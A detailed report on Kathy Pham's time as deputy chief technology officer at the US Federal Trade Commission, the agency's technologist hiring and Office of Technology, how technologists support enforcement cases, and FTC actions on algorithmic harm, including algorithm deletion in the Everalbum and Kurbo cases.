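# Kathy Pham as Deputy Chief Technology Officer of the US Federal Trade Commission

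## Pham's post and the growth of the FTC's technologist staff

Kathy Pham is a computer scientist and product manager who became deputy chief technology officer of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in the autumn of 2021. The FTC enforces consumer protection and competition law. Lina Khan had become its chair that June, and the agency was trying to recruit engineers, designers, data scientists, product managers and technology researchers to work with its lawyers on cases and policy. It had nine such technologists in October 2021. In February 2023 it set up a central Office of Technology, and in the same year Pham moved to the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the president and the White House. Public sources describe the growth of the staff in more detail than Pham's part in it, which is covered mostly in short biographies.

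### The Commission and Section 5

Congress created the FTC in 1914. The agency's main legal tool is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair methods of competition and unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choice. A practice can be unfair without being deceptive, but the FTC must show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. People inside the agency disagree about how broadly those conditions apply. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC* (2026), recalls that Andrew Ferguson, now the chair, dissented in 2024 from a settlement with the maker of an AI writing tool, arguing that the majority had not shown such an injury.

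Section 5 covers any technology a company might use. In the FTC's *A Century of Technological Evolution at the Federal Trade Commission* (2023), Stephanie Nguyen, then the chief technologist, traced the agency's technical work back to the radio advertisements of the 1930s. A Special Board of Investigation reviewed large numbers of broadcast transcripts, staff asked advertisers for product samples and formulas, and scientists at other agencies advised on the medical claims. For software, code, data and internal records take the place of product samples, and the agency needs people who can read them.

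Five commissioners head the FTC. The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them. They vote on whether to sue a company, accept a settlement or adopt a policy. One of them serves as chair, and also runs the staff and picks its senior officials. The FTC has three bureaus under the commissioners. Consumer Protection and Competition investigate companies and recommend cases, and Economics supplies analysis. The commissioners have traditionally come from both parties, but President Trump fired the two Democrats in 2025, and a further departure that November left only two Republicans, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC's Holyoak Departs to Become Interim US Attorney in Utah* (2025). The Supreme Court held in June 2026 that the president may dismiss commissioners in this way, a ruling that Mike Masnick attacks in Techdirt's *Alvaro Bedoya* archive.

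The FTC's chief technology officer (CTO), whom the agency also calls its chief technologist, is the chair's senior technical adviser and has no vote. Pham was a deputy to the CTO. The Commission itself issued the complaints and policy statements of 2021 and 2022, so her rank alone is not evidence that she shaped any of them.

### Pham's career, title and dates

Pham studied computer science at Georgia Tech and at Supélec in France. The Harvard Kennedy School, where she teaches, lists product, engineering and data science jobs at Google, IBM and the health software company Harris Healthcare. In 2014 she left Google to become a founding product and engineering member of the US Digital Service, a new White House unit that recruited people from technology companies to build and repair government services. The FTC's technologist team included other people who had worked on the Digital Service.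 Erie Meyer, the chief technologist until October 2021, had been on the team that helped to launch it, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Nguyen had also worked there, according to the FTC.

At Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, she worked on how universities train programmers. In 2018 Mozilla and three philanthropic organisations launched the Responsible Computer Science Challenge, with up to $3.5 million in prizes for US colleges that built ethics into undergraduate computing courses. Pham, then a Mozilla fellow, co-led it. The organisers had awarded the $3.5 million by 2021, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Responsible Computing Challenge*. At the Kennedy School she created a course called Product Management and Society, and has taught product management at Harvard Business School.

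The Kennedy School gives Pham's FTC title as "first Deputy Chief Technology Officer of Product and Engineering". "First" applies only to the full title, because Nguyen had been deputy chief technologist before her. Biographies from Pham's time at the agency leave out "Product and Engineering".

The closest thing to an official definition of those words is in a later FTC recruitment page, *We're hiring*, from about 2023. Applicants needed at least a year of specialised experience in one of four fields: software engineering, design, technology research and policy, or product management and development. Engineering covered development processes, architecture and security, while product covered delivery, strategy and "capacity building". Pham's title combines two of the four fields, and she had worked in both. In a company, a product manager decides what a product should do, whom it is for, and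 which features come first. The FTC builds little of that kind, so her title more likely described her expertise and perhaps the staff she oversaw. Nguyen's 2023 post supports that reading. She wrote that the agency's technologists were coming to translate complex systems and work with attorneys, which went beyond building products and services.

The first public notice of Pham's appointment is the Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Congratulates Kathy Pham on Federal Trade Commission Deputy Chief Technology Role* (2021), posted on 28 October. A speaker biography, Unfinished's *Kathy Pham*, still lists her as deputy chief technologist for an event in New York on 21–24 September. It gives no year, but it must be 2022, because she had not yet been appointed in September 2021 and had left by September 2023. The Berkman Klein Center, Harvard's research centre on the internet and society, dates her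 appointment as the first executive director of the National AI Advisory Committee to 2023 and puts the FTC post before it. Neither Harvard biography gives a month. She was therefore at the FTC until at least September 2022 and had left by some point in 2023, but her exact leaving date is unknown.

She held other posts in the same period. Georgia Tech's *Kathy Pham, B.S. CS '07, M.S. CS '09* lists her as deputy CTO, a senior adviser at Mozilla, an expert at the US Digital Service and a member of the Harvard faculty. It is unclear how she divided her time among the four roles.

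### From scattered technologists to a central office

The post of chief technologist dates from 2010. By April 2019 it had been vacant for about a year, according to Marketplace's *The FTC has no chief technologist as it weighs big tech investigations* (2019), even though then-chair Joseph Simons was planning a technology task force. The last person in the job told Marketplace that the agency had many other ways to get technical advice.

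Some of that advice came from technologists inside the bureaus. They worked in Consumer Protection's privacy division and Office of Technology Research and Investigation, and in Competition's Technology Enforcement Division. Lerone Banks, who joined in 2013, led technical investigations for the privacy division. Banks wrote on his LinkedIn profile, quoted in Digiday's *As the FTC takes aim at tech giants, the regulator just lost...* (2021), that his name "rarely appears on legal documents" although he had a hand in every significant technical matter in the bureau. This is his own account, but any technologist's work at the FTC, including Pham's, is hard to trace because lawyers sign the filings.

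Digiday's October 2021 report also gives the only firm headcount from these years, nine technologists across the agency, including Nguyen. For comparison, it cited figures from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, on technical specialists at European data protection authorities. Germany had 99, France and Spain 30 each, and Ireland 28. The comparison is rough because those authorities handle only data protection, while the FTC's nine also worked on competition and fraud. It still makes the FTC look very thinly staffed. Jessica Rich, a former head of the Bureau of Consumer Protection, blamed pay and the lack of a career path. She told Digiday that technologists who wanted to advance eventually left, and that those who stayed could be the only one in a division, with every lawyer coming to them for everything.

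In July 2021, three months before Khan's FTC took on Pham, Meyer announced at PrivacyCon, the agency's research conference, that it would move away from "a legalistic approach to addressing data abuses". She said future investigations would bring in privacy engineers, designers, financial analysts and product managers, though "this won't happen overnight". Digiday's *Now hiring* (2021) describes the accompanying call for applicants, which sought people who knew advertising technology, AI, misinformation, privacy and social media to work in small teams beside the agency's attorneys. Pham has also argued for mixed teams.

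On 29 October 2021, the day after Mozilla's post about Pham, a researcher filed a public records request for documents on what she called the FTC's "new Technologist Hiring Program". In the request, *FTC Technologist Hiring Program* (Williams, 2021), she asked among other things for the number and nature of the hires. The agency eventually sent her documents.

By then Meyer had left for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a separate agency that polices lenders, which announced on 13 October that she would become its chief technologist. She had worked at the FTC for nearly three and a half years, first as adviser to a commissioner, but had been its chief technologist only since June. Two senior consumer protection officials also left for law firms that month. Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports, who had once worked in the FTC's technology research office, expected the agency to be "in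 a holding pattern on privacy for a little bit". Nguyen became acting chief technologist, and within weeks Pham was appointed to what was still a very small team.

The FTC was also short of money. For 2022 it asked Congress for $18.5 million to hire 110 more staff of all kinds, of whom 13 would work on privacy, data security and new marketing technology and 36 on mergers and anticompetitive conduct. President Biden's Build Back Better bill would have provided $1 billion over ten years for a new privacy bureau, but the bill never became law. The agency also sought technologists through a federal exchange programme, which let people work at the FTC for up to two years while their existing employers kept paying their salaries.

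In November 2021 the FTC announced that Meredith Whittaker, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, all from the AI Now Institute at New York University, would become senior advisers on AI, and that the law professor Olivier Sylvain would advise Khan, the chair, on technology. PYMNTS's *FTC Announces New Appointments In Leadership Positions* (2021) reported the appointments on 21 November. The four joined the Office of Policy Planning, which is separate from the CTO's team, and were to work with the CTO and the technologists in an informal AI Strategy Group. Given her post, Pham probably dealt with this group, but the announcement mentions the technologists only collectively. The appointments also gave the agency several possible sources of technical advice besides her for its AI policy of 2022.

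Nguyen was acting chief technologist for a year before she took the post permanently on 3 October 2022. The FTC announced her appointment together with that of a new public affairs director.

The Office of Technology came four months later. The commissioners approved it 4–0, with the fifth seat empty, and the agency announced it on 17 February 2023, according to the National Law Review. Nguyen was to head the office. The FTC said its staff would support investigations, advise on policy and research, and follow market trends. Technologists at the agency already did this kind of work, and Nguyen credited those in the bureaus with having shown its value. The new office changed how they were organised. Before 2023, each technologist belonged to a particular division or to the small group around the CTO. The new office had its own staff and budget and could send people wherever a case needed them.

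FedScoop's *Federal Trade Commission launches an Office of Technology* (2023) reported that the office would double the number of technologists at the agency, and Engadget's *The FTC is opening a tech-focused office to help it keep up* (2023) said the number would more than double. Neither gave a starting figure, so the office's planned size is unclear. Doubling the nine technologists the FTC had in October 2021 would make 18, but it had hired more since then, so the target was probably higher.

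The terms of employment partly addressed Rich's complaint about isolation but did little about her complaint about careers. A recruitment page from about 2023 offered full-time appointments of up to two years, which could be extended to a maximum of four, at no more than $191,900 a year. Appointees could not convert the job into a permanent one. The office therefore depended on constant recruitment, which left it vulnerable when the politics changed.

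### Pham's share in building the office

In All Tech Is Human's *Kathy Pham profile interview*, Pham, by then a vice-president at the software company Workday, listed "building the first Office of Technology at the FTC" among the steps of her career. The office was a first for the agency, at least as a central body, but whether she built it depends on what counts as building.

The Commission created the office in the same year that Pham took up her committee post. Without a leaving date, it is unclear whether she left before the announcement or stayed for the opening months. If she had already left, "building" must refer to groundwork such as recruiting people, working out how technologists and attorneys should divide their tasks, and making the case for a permanent office. That would fit the dates well, since her documented service, from October 2021 to at least September 2022, covers most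 of the time between Meyer's hiring call and the vote, and Nguyen was only acting chief for nearly all of it. A deputy in so small a team would normally have shared in such work. This evidence is circumstantial, though, and no document from the period assigns any of these tasks to her by name.

The agency's own accounts neither confirm nor contradict Pham's. Nguyen's official FTC biography credits her with having "spearheaded and launched" the office, which she headed, but this does not rule out contributions from others. At the end of her launch post, Nguyen thanked "current and alumni FTC technologists" for building the foundations, a phrase that includes Pham whether or not she was still on the staff. In a note to the same post, Nguyen thanked 21 named colleagues, several of them attorneys or bureau managers, for reviewing the text. Pham is not among them, but this has no bearing on her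 role in the office's creation. The FTC was just as general in a farewell post from the end of Khan's term, thanking the colleagues, "past and present, who built the Office of Technology and team CTO".

Both Harvard biographies mention Pham's deputy post but not the office. The omission is weak evidence either way, because they summarize a long career in a few paragraphs. At most, the sources show that Pham was a senior member of the team from which the office grew, which makes her claim to have helped build it plausible. She does not say she led the effort, a claim that would conflict with the credit the FTC gives Nguyen.

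### The office after Nguyen

Under Khan, the FTC planned to keep expanding the office. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, summarised the agency's budget request for 2025 as providing for more software engineers, user experience designers and technology researchers, partly to reduce its reliance on outside consultants. After the administration changed, Jake Denton, a technology policy researcher from the conservative Heritage Foundation who had finished university in 2021, replaced Nguyen in February 2025, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *FTC hires Heritage Foundation policy alum as tech chief* (2025).

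Within weeks, around a dozen FTC employees lost their jobs on a single Friday, some of them in the Office of Technology, according to sources cited in Nextgov/FCW's *FTC removes around a dozen staff* (2025). The two big enforcement bureaus and the public affairs office also lost people, but the report does not say how many each office lost. The cuts were part of a government-wide programme that started with probationary employees, or recent hires. The Office of Technology, two years old and still recruiting, would have had many of them.

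In May 2025 Ferguson told a House committee that he wanted to cut the agency to about 1,100 full-time employees, roughly 15% fewer than at the start of the year, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Chair Says He Wants to Reduce Agency Staffing Levels by 15%* (2025). Reuters reporter Jody Godoy wrote that 94 people had left by then and 1,221 remained. Ferguson said that Khan had hired more staff than the agency could afford. These figures cover the whole FTC and do not show how many of those who left were technologists.

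The office remained in the FTC's *Organization Chart* (2025), dated 5 December, with Ian Mason as acting head. Denton had therefore left the post within ten months, on a date the agency does not seem to have announced. In January 2026 the FTC still described the office's work under the same three headings as in 2023 and still invited applications. Mason was still acting chief technology officer, and the office's page did not list the number of staff.

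## What technologists do in an enforcement case, and Pham's argument for mixed teams

An enforcement technologist uses knowledge of how companies build and run technology to help an agency work out whether a company has broken the law, prove it and stop the conduct. Colleagues do not always recognise the job. Erie Meyer, the former FTC chief technologist, said in a Lawfare podcast, Sherman, Meyer and colleagues' *How Technologists Can Help Regulators with Erie Meyer and Laura Edelson* (2025), that people sometimes ask the first technical person in an office about fixing the printer. The IT department buys hardware, installs software and deals with faults, and Georgetown Law's *Working with Technologists at [Insert Agency / Organization]* (2025), a form for agencies to adapt, lists such tasks among the things technologists "mostly don't do". Senior technologists may also work on an agency's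 own systems. Laura Edelson, a computer scientist who was chief technologist of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, drew up a plan to modernise the division's systems because it could not handle the data in the cases it wanted to bring.

Staff technologists can work on a case from the first suspicion and carry what they learn into the next one, whereas an outside expert witness usually joins for a single case and gives an opinion in court. Nguyen wrote for the FTC in February 2023 that the agency could not "rely solely on a case-by-case approach to engaging experts". But the FTC also told applicants for staff technologist jobs that they might serve as expert witnesses themselves or help find outside ones.

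Pham, like Nguyen, had come from the US Digital Service, where technologists built services rather than investigating companies. Their skills carry over to enforcement because people who have run a product team know what records it keeps. On the podcast, Meyer said that to investigate a "dark pattern", an interface designed to steer people into choices they would not otherwise make, she would ask for the product team's key performance indicators, the numbers it uses to judge its success. For a chatbot that flatters its users, she would ask for the A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions to different users and compares the results. A product manager would know to ask for both, which is a good reason for the FTC to have wanted someone with Pham's background, though no public document shows her working on a particular case.

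### One investigation, step by step

Suppose many landlords in a city set their rents with the same software, and tenants notice that rents are rising together. The FTC and the Justice Department addressed this issue in a joint court brief, arguing that "price fixing through an algorithm is still price fixing", as Nguyen (2024) told a research conference in *The Great Doing*. The tasks described here come mostly from the FTC's recruitment page and the Georgetown template.

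Before the FTC demands anything from the software company, a technologist reviews what the company has already published, such as manuals, product demonstrations, terms of service and sales material. The technologist is checking whether the suspected practice is technically plausible and in current use. If the company had promised landlords, in a brochure, prices based on their competitors' signed leases, the suspicion would be worth pursuing.

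Mistakes at this stage can misdirect a whole investigation. During the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data, an attorney told Meyer that the problem would go away if Facebook stopped tracking people on its own site. Meyer opened the website of the attorney's small-town newspaper and used the browser's developer tools to show a tracking pixel, a piece of code that was reporting visits to another company. An investigation based on the attorney's first idea would have missed tracking on sites other than Facebook's.

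The FTC then sends a civil investigative demand, a legally binding request, similar to a subpoena, for documents, data or answers. If the FTC makes a vague request, such as asking the company to explain how its software sets rents, the company could truthfully reply that it uses advanced analytics to reflect market conditions, and the FTC would learn almost nothing. Nguyen gave a better request in *How the FTC's new technology office will regulate Big Tech*, a Marketplace interview from 24 March 2023. She asks how the company develops and implements its pricing models, and then for the "inputs and variables and parameters" of the algorithms.

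A toy pricing rule with invented numbers shows what those words add:

recommended rent = last rent + *a* × (competitors' average rent − last rent) − *b* × (number of empty flats)

The inputs are the data the system uses, here the landlord's own records and the competitors' rents. The variables are the quantities in the rule: last rent, competitors' average and empty flats. The parameters, *a* and *b*, set how strongly the variables affect the price. If the last rent was $2,000, the competitors' average is $2,200, five flats are empty, *a* is 0.5 and *b* is $10, the software recommends $2,050. With *a* at zero it would recommend $1,950, so the competitors' rents have added $100. The list of inputs would also show whether those rents came from public advertisements or confidential leases, which matters a great deal in a price-fixing case. The answer about market conditions would be true in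 all these situations.

Many real systems have too many parameters for anyone to work out their effect this way. Edelson's remedy is to test the model under a range of conditions and see what it does, so the demand must also cover the model itself or some way of running it. The demand should specify dates as well, because companies change their software constantly. Meyer said that when a company's representatives claimed in negotiations that it had no such records or could not produce them, someone on her team would ask what it used for version control, the system in which programmers store each change to their code. Edelson said that engineers may save their code several times a day, and that a company can normally establish which version was running where and when. The FTC could therefore ask for the pricing model as it stood in the month when rents jumped.

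Companies also offer samples of their data. Meyer, who says "sampling is for ice cream", thinks a company picks its sample to show that it has done nothing wrong, and that an agency able to handle the full dataset should take it. Precise demands may still suit companies. A privacy officer at the compliance vendor Transcend told Bloomberg Government, in *Privacy Law Enforcement Enhanced By States' Tech Hiring Push*, that pointed questions are easier to answer than ones that leave the company guessing what the regulator wants. But a precise demand can also be very large, and a company asked for every lease in its database may not find that easier.

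When the material arrives, technologists read the source code, system diagrams and database layouts while the attorneys review emails and contracts. The technologists look for missing material. If a diagram shows a feed of competitors' leases and the company has produced no such data, the FTC can ask for it. They also help prepare and conduct depositions, or sworn interviews, of engineers and product managers. Some discoveries at this stage are technically simple. In one of Meyer's cases, the size of the fine depended on how many people had seen a certain web page, and the attorneys believed nobody could know. Meyer showed them the page's analytics code for counting visitors.

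Technologists tell the attorneys which legal theories the facts can support, and the attorneys decide which to pursue. A price-fixing case against rent-setting software, for example, needs evidence of an agreement among competitors, not just evidence that the software raises rents. Relevant facts might include whether landlords knew that the system pooled their data, how often they overrode its recommendations, and whether the company made overriding them difficult. Meyer's question about performance indicators would also help, because a target for the share of recommendations that landlords accept would be a written record of what the product team was trying to achieve.

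Nguyen defines a remedy as the changes a company must make under a settlement or court judgment. Under the template, technologists turn goals such as "improve transparency" into concrete technical commitments. The Commission's 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which it accused of wrongly tagging customers as shoplifters, contained such commitments. According to Nguyen, the order banned facial recognition for surveillance for five years, required accuracy tests before the company deployed any such system, and ruled out low-quality images that lead to false matches. In the rent case, an order might forbid the use of competitors' confidential leases. A technologist would check whether the same information could get back in through another variable, such as a "neighbourhood index" calculated from those leases. They would also work out which logs an outside assessor would need to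 see. In other cases, companies have had to delete the algorithm.

If the company fights the case, attorneys still make the arguments, while technologists draft or check the technical parts of the complaint, prepare diagrams for the judge, work with the outside experts, and look for contradictions in the testimony of the company's witnesses.

This account comes almost entirely from people who have done the work or recruited for it. It is a reliable guide to what technologists are meant to do, but it is much less clear how often FTC case teams worked this way in 2021 and 2022, when the agency had very few technologists.

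### Pham's argument about the language gap

Pham has argued for mixed teams since before she joined the FTC. In April 2018 she was the featured speaker at a Harvard event called "Honoring All Expertise", listed by the Berkman Klein Center. In *Want to fix big tech?* (28 May 2019), an essay on computing degrees, she wrote that the opinions of engineers and computer scientists overshadow those of designers and people trained in the humanities. She thought this imbalance carried over into products, including systems that decide who qualifies for a mortgage or how much someone pays for insurance. In February 2024, after leaving the FTC, she wrote in Reuters that "tech companies must prioritize a broad range of expertise" to make AI systems more trustworthy (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, *At tech companies, let's share the reins*, 2024).

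Pham makes her fullest case for mixed teams in her undated interview with All Tech Is Human, given while she was at Workday, after she had left the FTC. She called the "language gap between disciplines" the biggest barrier she had seen to responsible technology. She uses "language" to mean a discipline's own priorities, assumptions and shared knowledge. A team responsible for spotting social harms may fail to express a concern in terms that engineers can act on, and engineers may fail to explain their difficulties to that team, so the concern never leads to a change in the product. Pham proposes placing "champions" for responsible technology inside product teams, as some companies already do for security. She wants product teams to help shape the principles and the specialists to take part in product decisions.

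All of this concerns companies, so applying it to the FTC is an inference, though the rent case suggests it is reasonable. The civil investigative demand requires the knowledge of both an attorney who suspects collusion and an engineer who can read a pricing model. Edelson's experience also fits. On the podcast by Sherman and colleagues, she said that computer scientists interrupt each other when they don't understand something, while the lawyers she worked with often stayed quiet, as if not understanding were their own fault. She learned to stop and ask them what they had understood.

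At the FTC, unlike at a company, lawyers have the status and technologists have to get themselves heard. This reverses the ranking Pham described in 2019. Placing a technologist in a case team does not by itself change that, which may be why the Georgetown template also asks for technologists in the agency's leadership. The FTC also faces an opponent. Engineers and ethics specialists inside a company misunderstand each other mostly by accident, but a company under investigation may benefit from the confusion, and Edelson suspects that its jargon is sometimes deliberately opaque. Mixed teams are therefore probably more valuable to an enforcer than to a company.

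It is unknown whether Pham made this argument inside the FTC. There appears to be no published text of her remarks on enforcement while she held the post. Her speaker page for the Unfinished conference in September 2022 is only a biography. The Berkman Klein Center's list of her writings and events has nothing dated between April 2021 and February 2024. Her own website lists talks and articles on ethics, teaching and AI, but none has a title about the FTC's cases.

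### The limits of expertise

Pham's argument depends on misunderstanding being the obstacle, but often the obstacle is something else. If the landlords in the rent case had each chosen the software independently, without agreeing to anything, a perfect understanding of its parameters might only have confirmed that the FTC had no price-fixing case. An engineer also could not have settled Ferguson's dispute with the majority over the AI writing tool by reading its code.

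Money is another limit. Meyer said that in many states one person leads all the consumer protection and privacy work. In response to the objection about cost, Edelson said that technologists are cheap for what they deliver and that she had saved the government far more than it paid her, but she gave no figures. *Working with Technologists* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) is a guide for state enforcers, published in July, that Edelson co-wrote and that the template accompanies. It suggests that an agency with no technologists approach its state's digital service team, borrow staff from other agencies or universities, ask the non-profit US Digital Response for free help, or interest academics in its open questions. These steps can get an agency started, but an academic who helps for a few weeks will not be there when the company disputes the demand.

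Political will is the hardest limit to overcome, because an agency can keep its technologists but give them nothing to do. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), where Meyer went after the FTC, had built its own technologist programme. By October 2025, she said, the administration had fired and reinstated the CFPB's technologists several times, and court records suggested that it was not letting staff do work such as supervising big technology companies in finance.

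IAPP's *Smart tech laws need technical expertise* credits the understanding of data brokers on Khan's team for the actions against two such companies, Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics. That may be right, but Khan also wanted such cases, so it is difficult to separate the effect of the expertise from that of her priorities as chair. A list of results that the agency published at the end of her term, FTC (2025), says that technologists worked directly with the attorneys, but credits the enforcement actions to the FTC as a whole.

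### Central offices and short terms

The Office of Technology was a central body, which seems at odds with Pham's idea of placing champions inside the teams they are meant to influence. But a central office makes it easier to share rare skills. According to an FTC summit transcript (2024), Nguyen had hired about a dozen people by January 2024, including a geneticist who knew machine learning in health and a privacy engineer who had worked on AI safeguards for children. If the FTC had divided them permanently among its divisions, the geneticist might have spent years in one with no health cases. However, a central team may hear about a case too late. The Georgetown Law template warns that technologists are much less useful when attorneys bring them in late or tell them little, and asks for them to attend the case team's regular meetings.

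In practice, the FTC combined a central office with technical staff in the bureaus. Nguyen planned "core triage points" with the two enforcement bureaus to sort out which cases needed her staff, and the bureaus kept their own technical people. The CFPB went further towards embedding. Its senior technologists reported to the heads of enforcement and supervision, and the others worked inside project teams, according to the CFPB's *Hiring technologists to protect consumers*. All of them also belonged to one group that met regularly with the chief technologist. On paper, this is the closest match to Pham's proposal, and it addresses the isolation that technologists had suffered in the FTC's divisions. Nobody seems to have compared the results of the two models. Pham's argument depends on where technologists spend their working days, so a central office can meet its terms by lending them out early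 and for long enough.

Short terms are a more serious weakness. FTC technologists could stay for four years at most, and large cases last longer than that. The agency sued Facebook, now Meta, in December 2020 and was still pursuing the case in January 2025, by which time a technologist hired on the day of the filing would have had to leave. According to the Future of Life Institute, the 2025 budget request also included developing institutional knowledge as an aim, which would be difficult in an office whose whole staff might turn over every four years.

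One reply is that people who have just left industry know how companies work now, while a permanent employee's knowledge goes out of date. Another is that methods can outlast the people who devised them if someone writes them down. According to the FTC, its Office of Technology published a staff report on building technical capacity in March 2024, with a sample job description for other agencies. Edelson's modernisation plan for the Antitrust Division began in 2023. By her estimate, it was about halfway done in October 2025, after she had returned to academia.

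Written methods preserve only part of what a technologist knows, however. An attorney can learn from a template to ask about version control, but not how to judge whether the company's answer is plausible. Some of the remaining knowledge left the agencies with their staff. By the time the Georgetown guide was written, all four of its authors had left senior technology posts at the FTC, the CFPB or the Justice Department. Some of what federal agencies lost may have reached the states, where Meyer thought perhaps 20 attorneys general now had technical staff of some kind.

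## Algorithmic harms, data practices and AI claims at the FTC in 2021 and 2022

When Pham arrived at the FTC in October 2021, the agency was already trying to determine how far Section 5 applies to automated systems and the data behind them. Much of this work concerned algorithmic harm, which is injury to people from an automated system's design, data or use. Some concerned data practices, meaning how companies collect, use, keep and protect personal information. AI claims, or what companies tell customers about their AI products, got less attention until later. The commissioners disagreed about much of this work, and several of the main decisions predate her arrival.

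### Algorithmic harm

In August 2021, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner who had been acting chair before Khan, described six types of algorithmic harm in *Algorithms and Economic Justice* (Slaughter, Kopec and Batal, 2021). A system may have faulty inputs, produce faulty conclusions from good inputs, or go into use without adequate testing. Even a system that works as intended may discriminate through proxies, encourage companies to collect ever more personal data, or weaken competition.

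Their examples show that this takes little bad intent. Amazon trained a hiring algorithm on past applicants' CVs, most of which came from men. The algorithm kept reproducing that pattern despite the engineers' efforts, and the company abandoned it before using it. When the pandemic stopped exams for the International Baccalaureate, a school diploma, the organisers predicted students' scores partly from how earlier students at the same school had done. A strong student at a weak school could therefore get a lower score than the exam would have given, and some reportedly lost scholarships or university places. Proxy discrimination can be harder to notice. The Princeton Review priced its test preparation by postcode, which didn't require anyone to enter a customer's race, but the news organisation ProPublica found that Asian customers were almost twice as likely as others to get a higher price.

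The unfairness test in Section 5 could cover the last example. The injury is the extra money customers pay, which they cannot reasonably avoid if they don't know that the price depends on their address. The company could answer that lower prices elsewhere let more families afford the course, and the FTC would have to show that this benefit did not outweigh the injury. Slaughter and colleagues admit that such requirements make unfairness "an imperfect tool", but still want the FTC to use it aggressively.

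They also rely on narrower laws. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and its rules let lenders collect data on race and sex to test their own systems. Very few do this outside mortgage lending. Slaughter and colleagues suspect that lenders fear the results would become evidence against them, and suggest that enforcers treat such testing as a sign of good faith.

The paper did not bind the other commissioners. The FTC later took the approach the paper recommends in the 2023 Rite Aid case, where it treated the pharmacy chain's careless use of facial recognition as an unfair practice.

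### The 2022 report on AI and online harms

In 2021 Congress asked the FTC to examine how AI could detect or remove harmful material online, such as scams, fake reviews, illegal drug sales and election disinformation. The agency's response, which the commissioners voted 4–1 to send in June 2022, treated the detection tools themselves as a possible source of algorithmic harm. Staff found that the tools worked well on items recognisable without context, such as illegal goods or images of child sexual abuse, but badly on fraud and fake reviews, where context matters. People could also evade them with typos or euphemisms. Tools that trace networks of accounts might catch people using protected channels to discuss authoritarian governments. Since better detection needs more data, companies would also have a reason to watch their users more closely. Holland & Knight's *FTC* (2022), a law firm's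 summary, lists independent audits, access for outside researchers and trained human reviewers among the recommendations.

Noah Phillips, a Republican commissioner, dissented, saying that the FTC had not done the study Congress ordered and had produced "a kind of literature review" that cited its own staff too often, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Commissioner Says Agency Report on AI for Online Harms Did Not* (2022). He wanted the FTC to interview or survey the companies that use these tools. In *Remarks of Chair Lina M. Khan* (2022), Khan thanked the staff for "extensive interviews with stakeholders, including government partners". Her remarks are consistent with his criticism but do not answer the main part of it. Phillips and Christine Wilson, the other Republican, complained that staff had consulted no internet platforms, and Khan mentioned none.

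Wilson voted for the report but shared several of Phillips's criticisms. Both commissioners objected that the report sometimes treated a tool as ineffective because some harmful material got through. Their objection was reasonable, since a filter that stops 80 of every 100 scam messages may be well worth having. Its value depends on how many lawful messages it also blocks and what the alternatives cost, and they found no comparison of these in the report.

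They also worried that following the recommendations could expose companies to enforcement. Holland & Knight gives the example of OpenX, an advertising exchange that the FTC pursued in 2021 over children's data. OpenX used human reviewers to classify websites, and their work gave the company the "actual knowledge" that the FTC needed to obtain a penalty. A fully automated exchange, without the human oversight that the FTC recommends, might have escaped one.

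The report created no legal duties. Its technical findings are also dated, because it came out five months before ChatGPT and current language models handle context far better than the systems staff reviewed. Its concerns about audits and training data collection depend less on how well the tools perform.

### Algorithm deletion and the Kurbo case

Algorithm deletion, also called algorithmic disgorgement, is a remedy that requires a company to destroy models or algorithms built from unlawfully obtained data. The FTC first imposed it in 2019, on Cambridge Analytica, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*.

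The more important precedent is the case against Everalbum, whose app, Ever, stored people's photos. The company told users that it would not apply facial recognition unless they switched it on. According to the FTC, it had switched the feature on automatically for mobile users everywhere except three US states and the European Union, and users elsewhere could not turn it off. The company had also promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but it kept them. In May 2021, the Commission voted 4–0 to finalize an order requiring Everalbum to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had developed from users' photos and videos.

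Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, explained that deleting the photos was not enough because Everalbum had used the app to improve facial recognition technology that it sold to security and air travel clients. In an earlier case, against Google and YouTube, the Commission had let the companies keep algorithms improved with illegally obtained children's data. Chopra (2021) called the Everalbum order "an important course correction" in *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*.

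The technical reason is that training a model turns data into parameters, and the finished model can run without the data. Suppose the company in the earlier rent example had calculated *a* and *b* from leases it had no right to use. If it were ordered to delete only the leases, it could comply and still keep both numbers, and its software would still recommend $2,050.

The FTC extended the remedy to children's privacy in its case against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo. The companies marketed Kurbo's app, which tracked food, activity and weight, to children as young as eight. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) and its rules require such services to notify parents and get their consent before collecting personal information from children under 13.

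According to the FTC, the sign-up process encouraged children to say they were older. Between 2014 and 2019, hundreds of users who had claimed to be over 13 later changed their birth dates to show they were younger, and kept their access until FTC staff contacted the companies. Parents who signed up a child saw the privacy notice only if they clicked one link in a string of others. The companies kept children's information indefinitely unless a parent asked them to delete it.

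The Justice Department filed the complaint and proposed settlement for the FTC in February 2022, and a court approved the order on 3 March. The companies had to pay $1.5 million. They also had to delete the personal information they had already collected from children, unless they obtained a parent's consent within 30 days of the order. In future, they could keep such data for no more than a year after a child last used the app. They also had to destroy any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" from the children's data. The law firm Wilson Sonsini pointed out that this covers a model built mostly from lawful data. The companies had to confirm the destruction in a sworn statement, according to *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

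Kurbo executive Michael Colosi told a trade publication that the settlement was not an admission of wrongdoing. He said Kurbo had never aimed advertising at children or sold data to third parties, according to NutritionInsight's *Weight watching for children?* (2022). The allegation was about notice, consent and how long the companies kept the data, which neither statement addressed.

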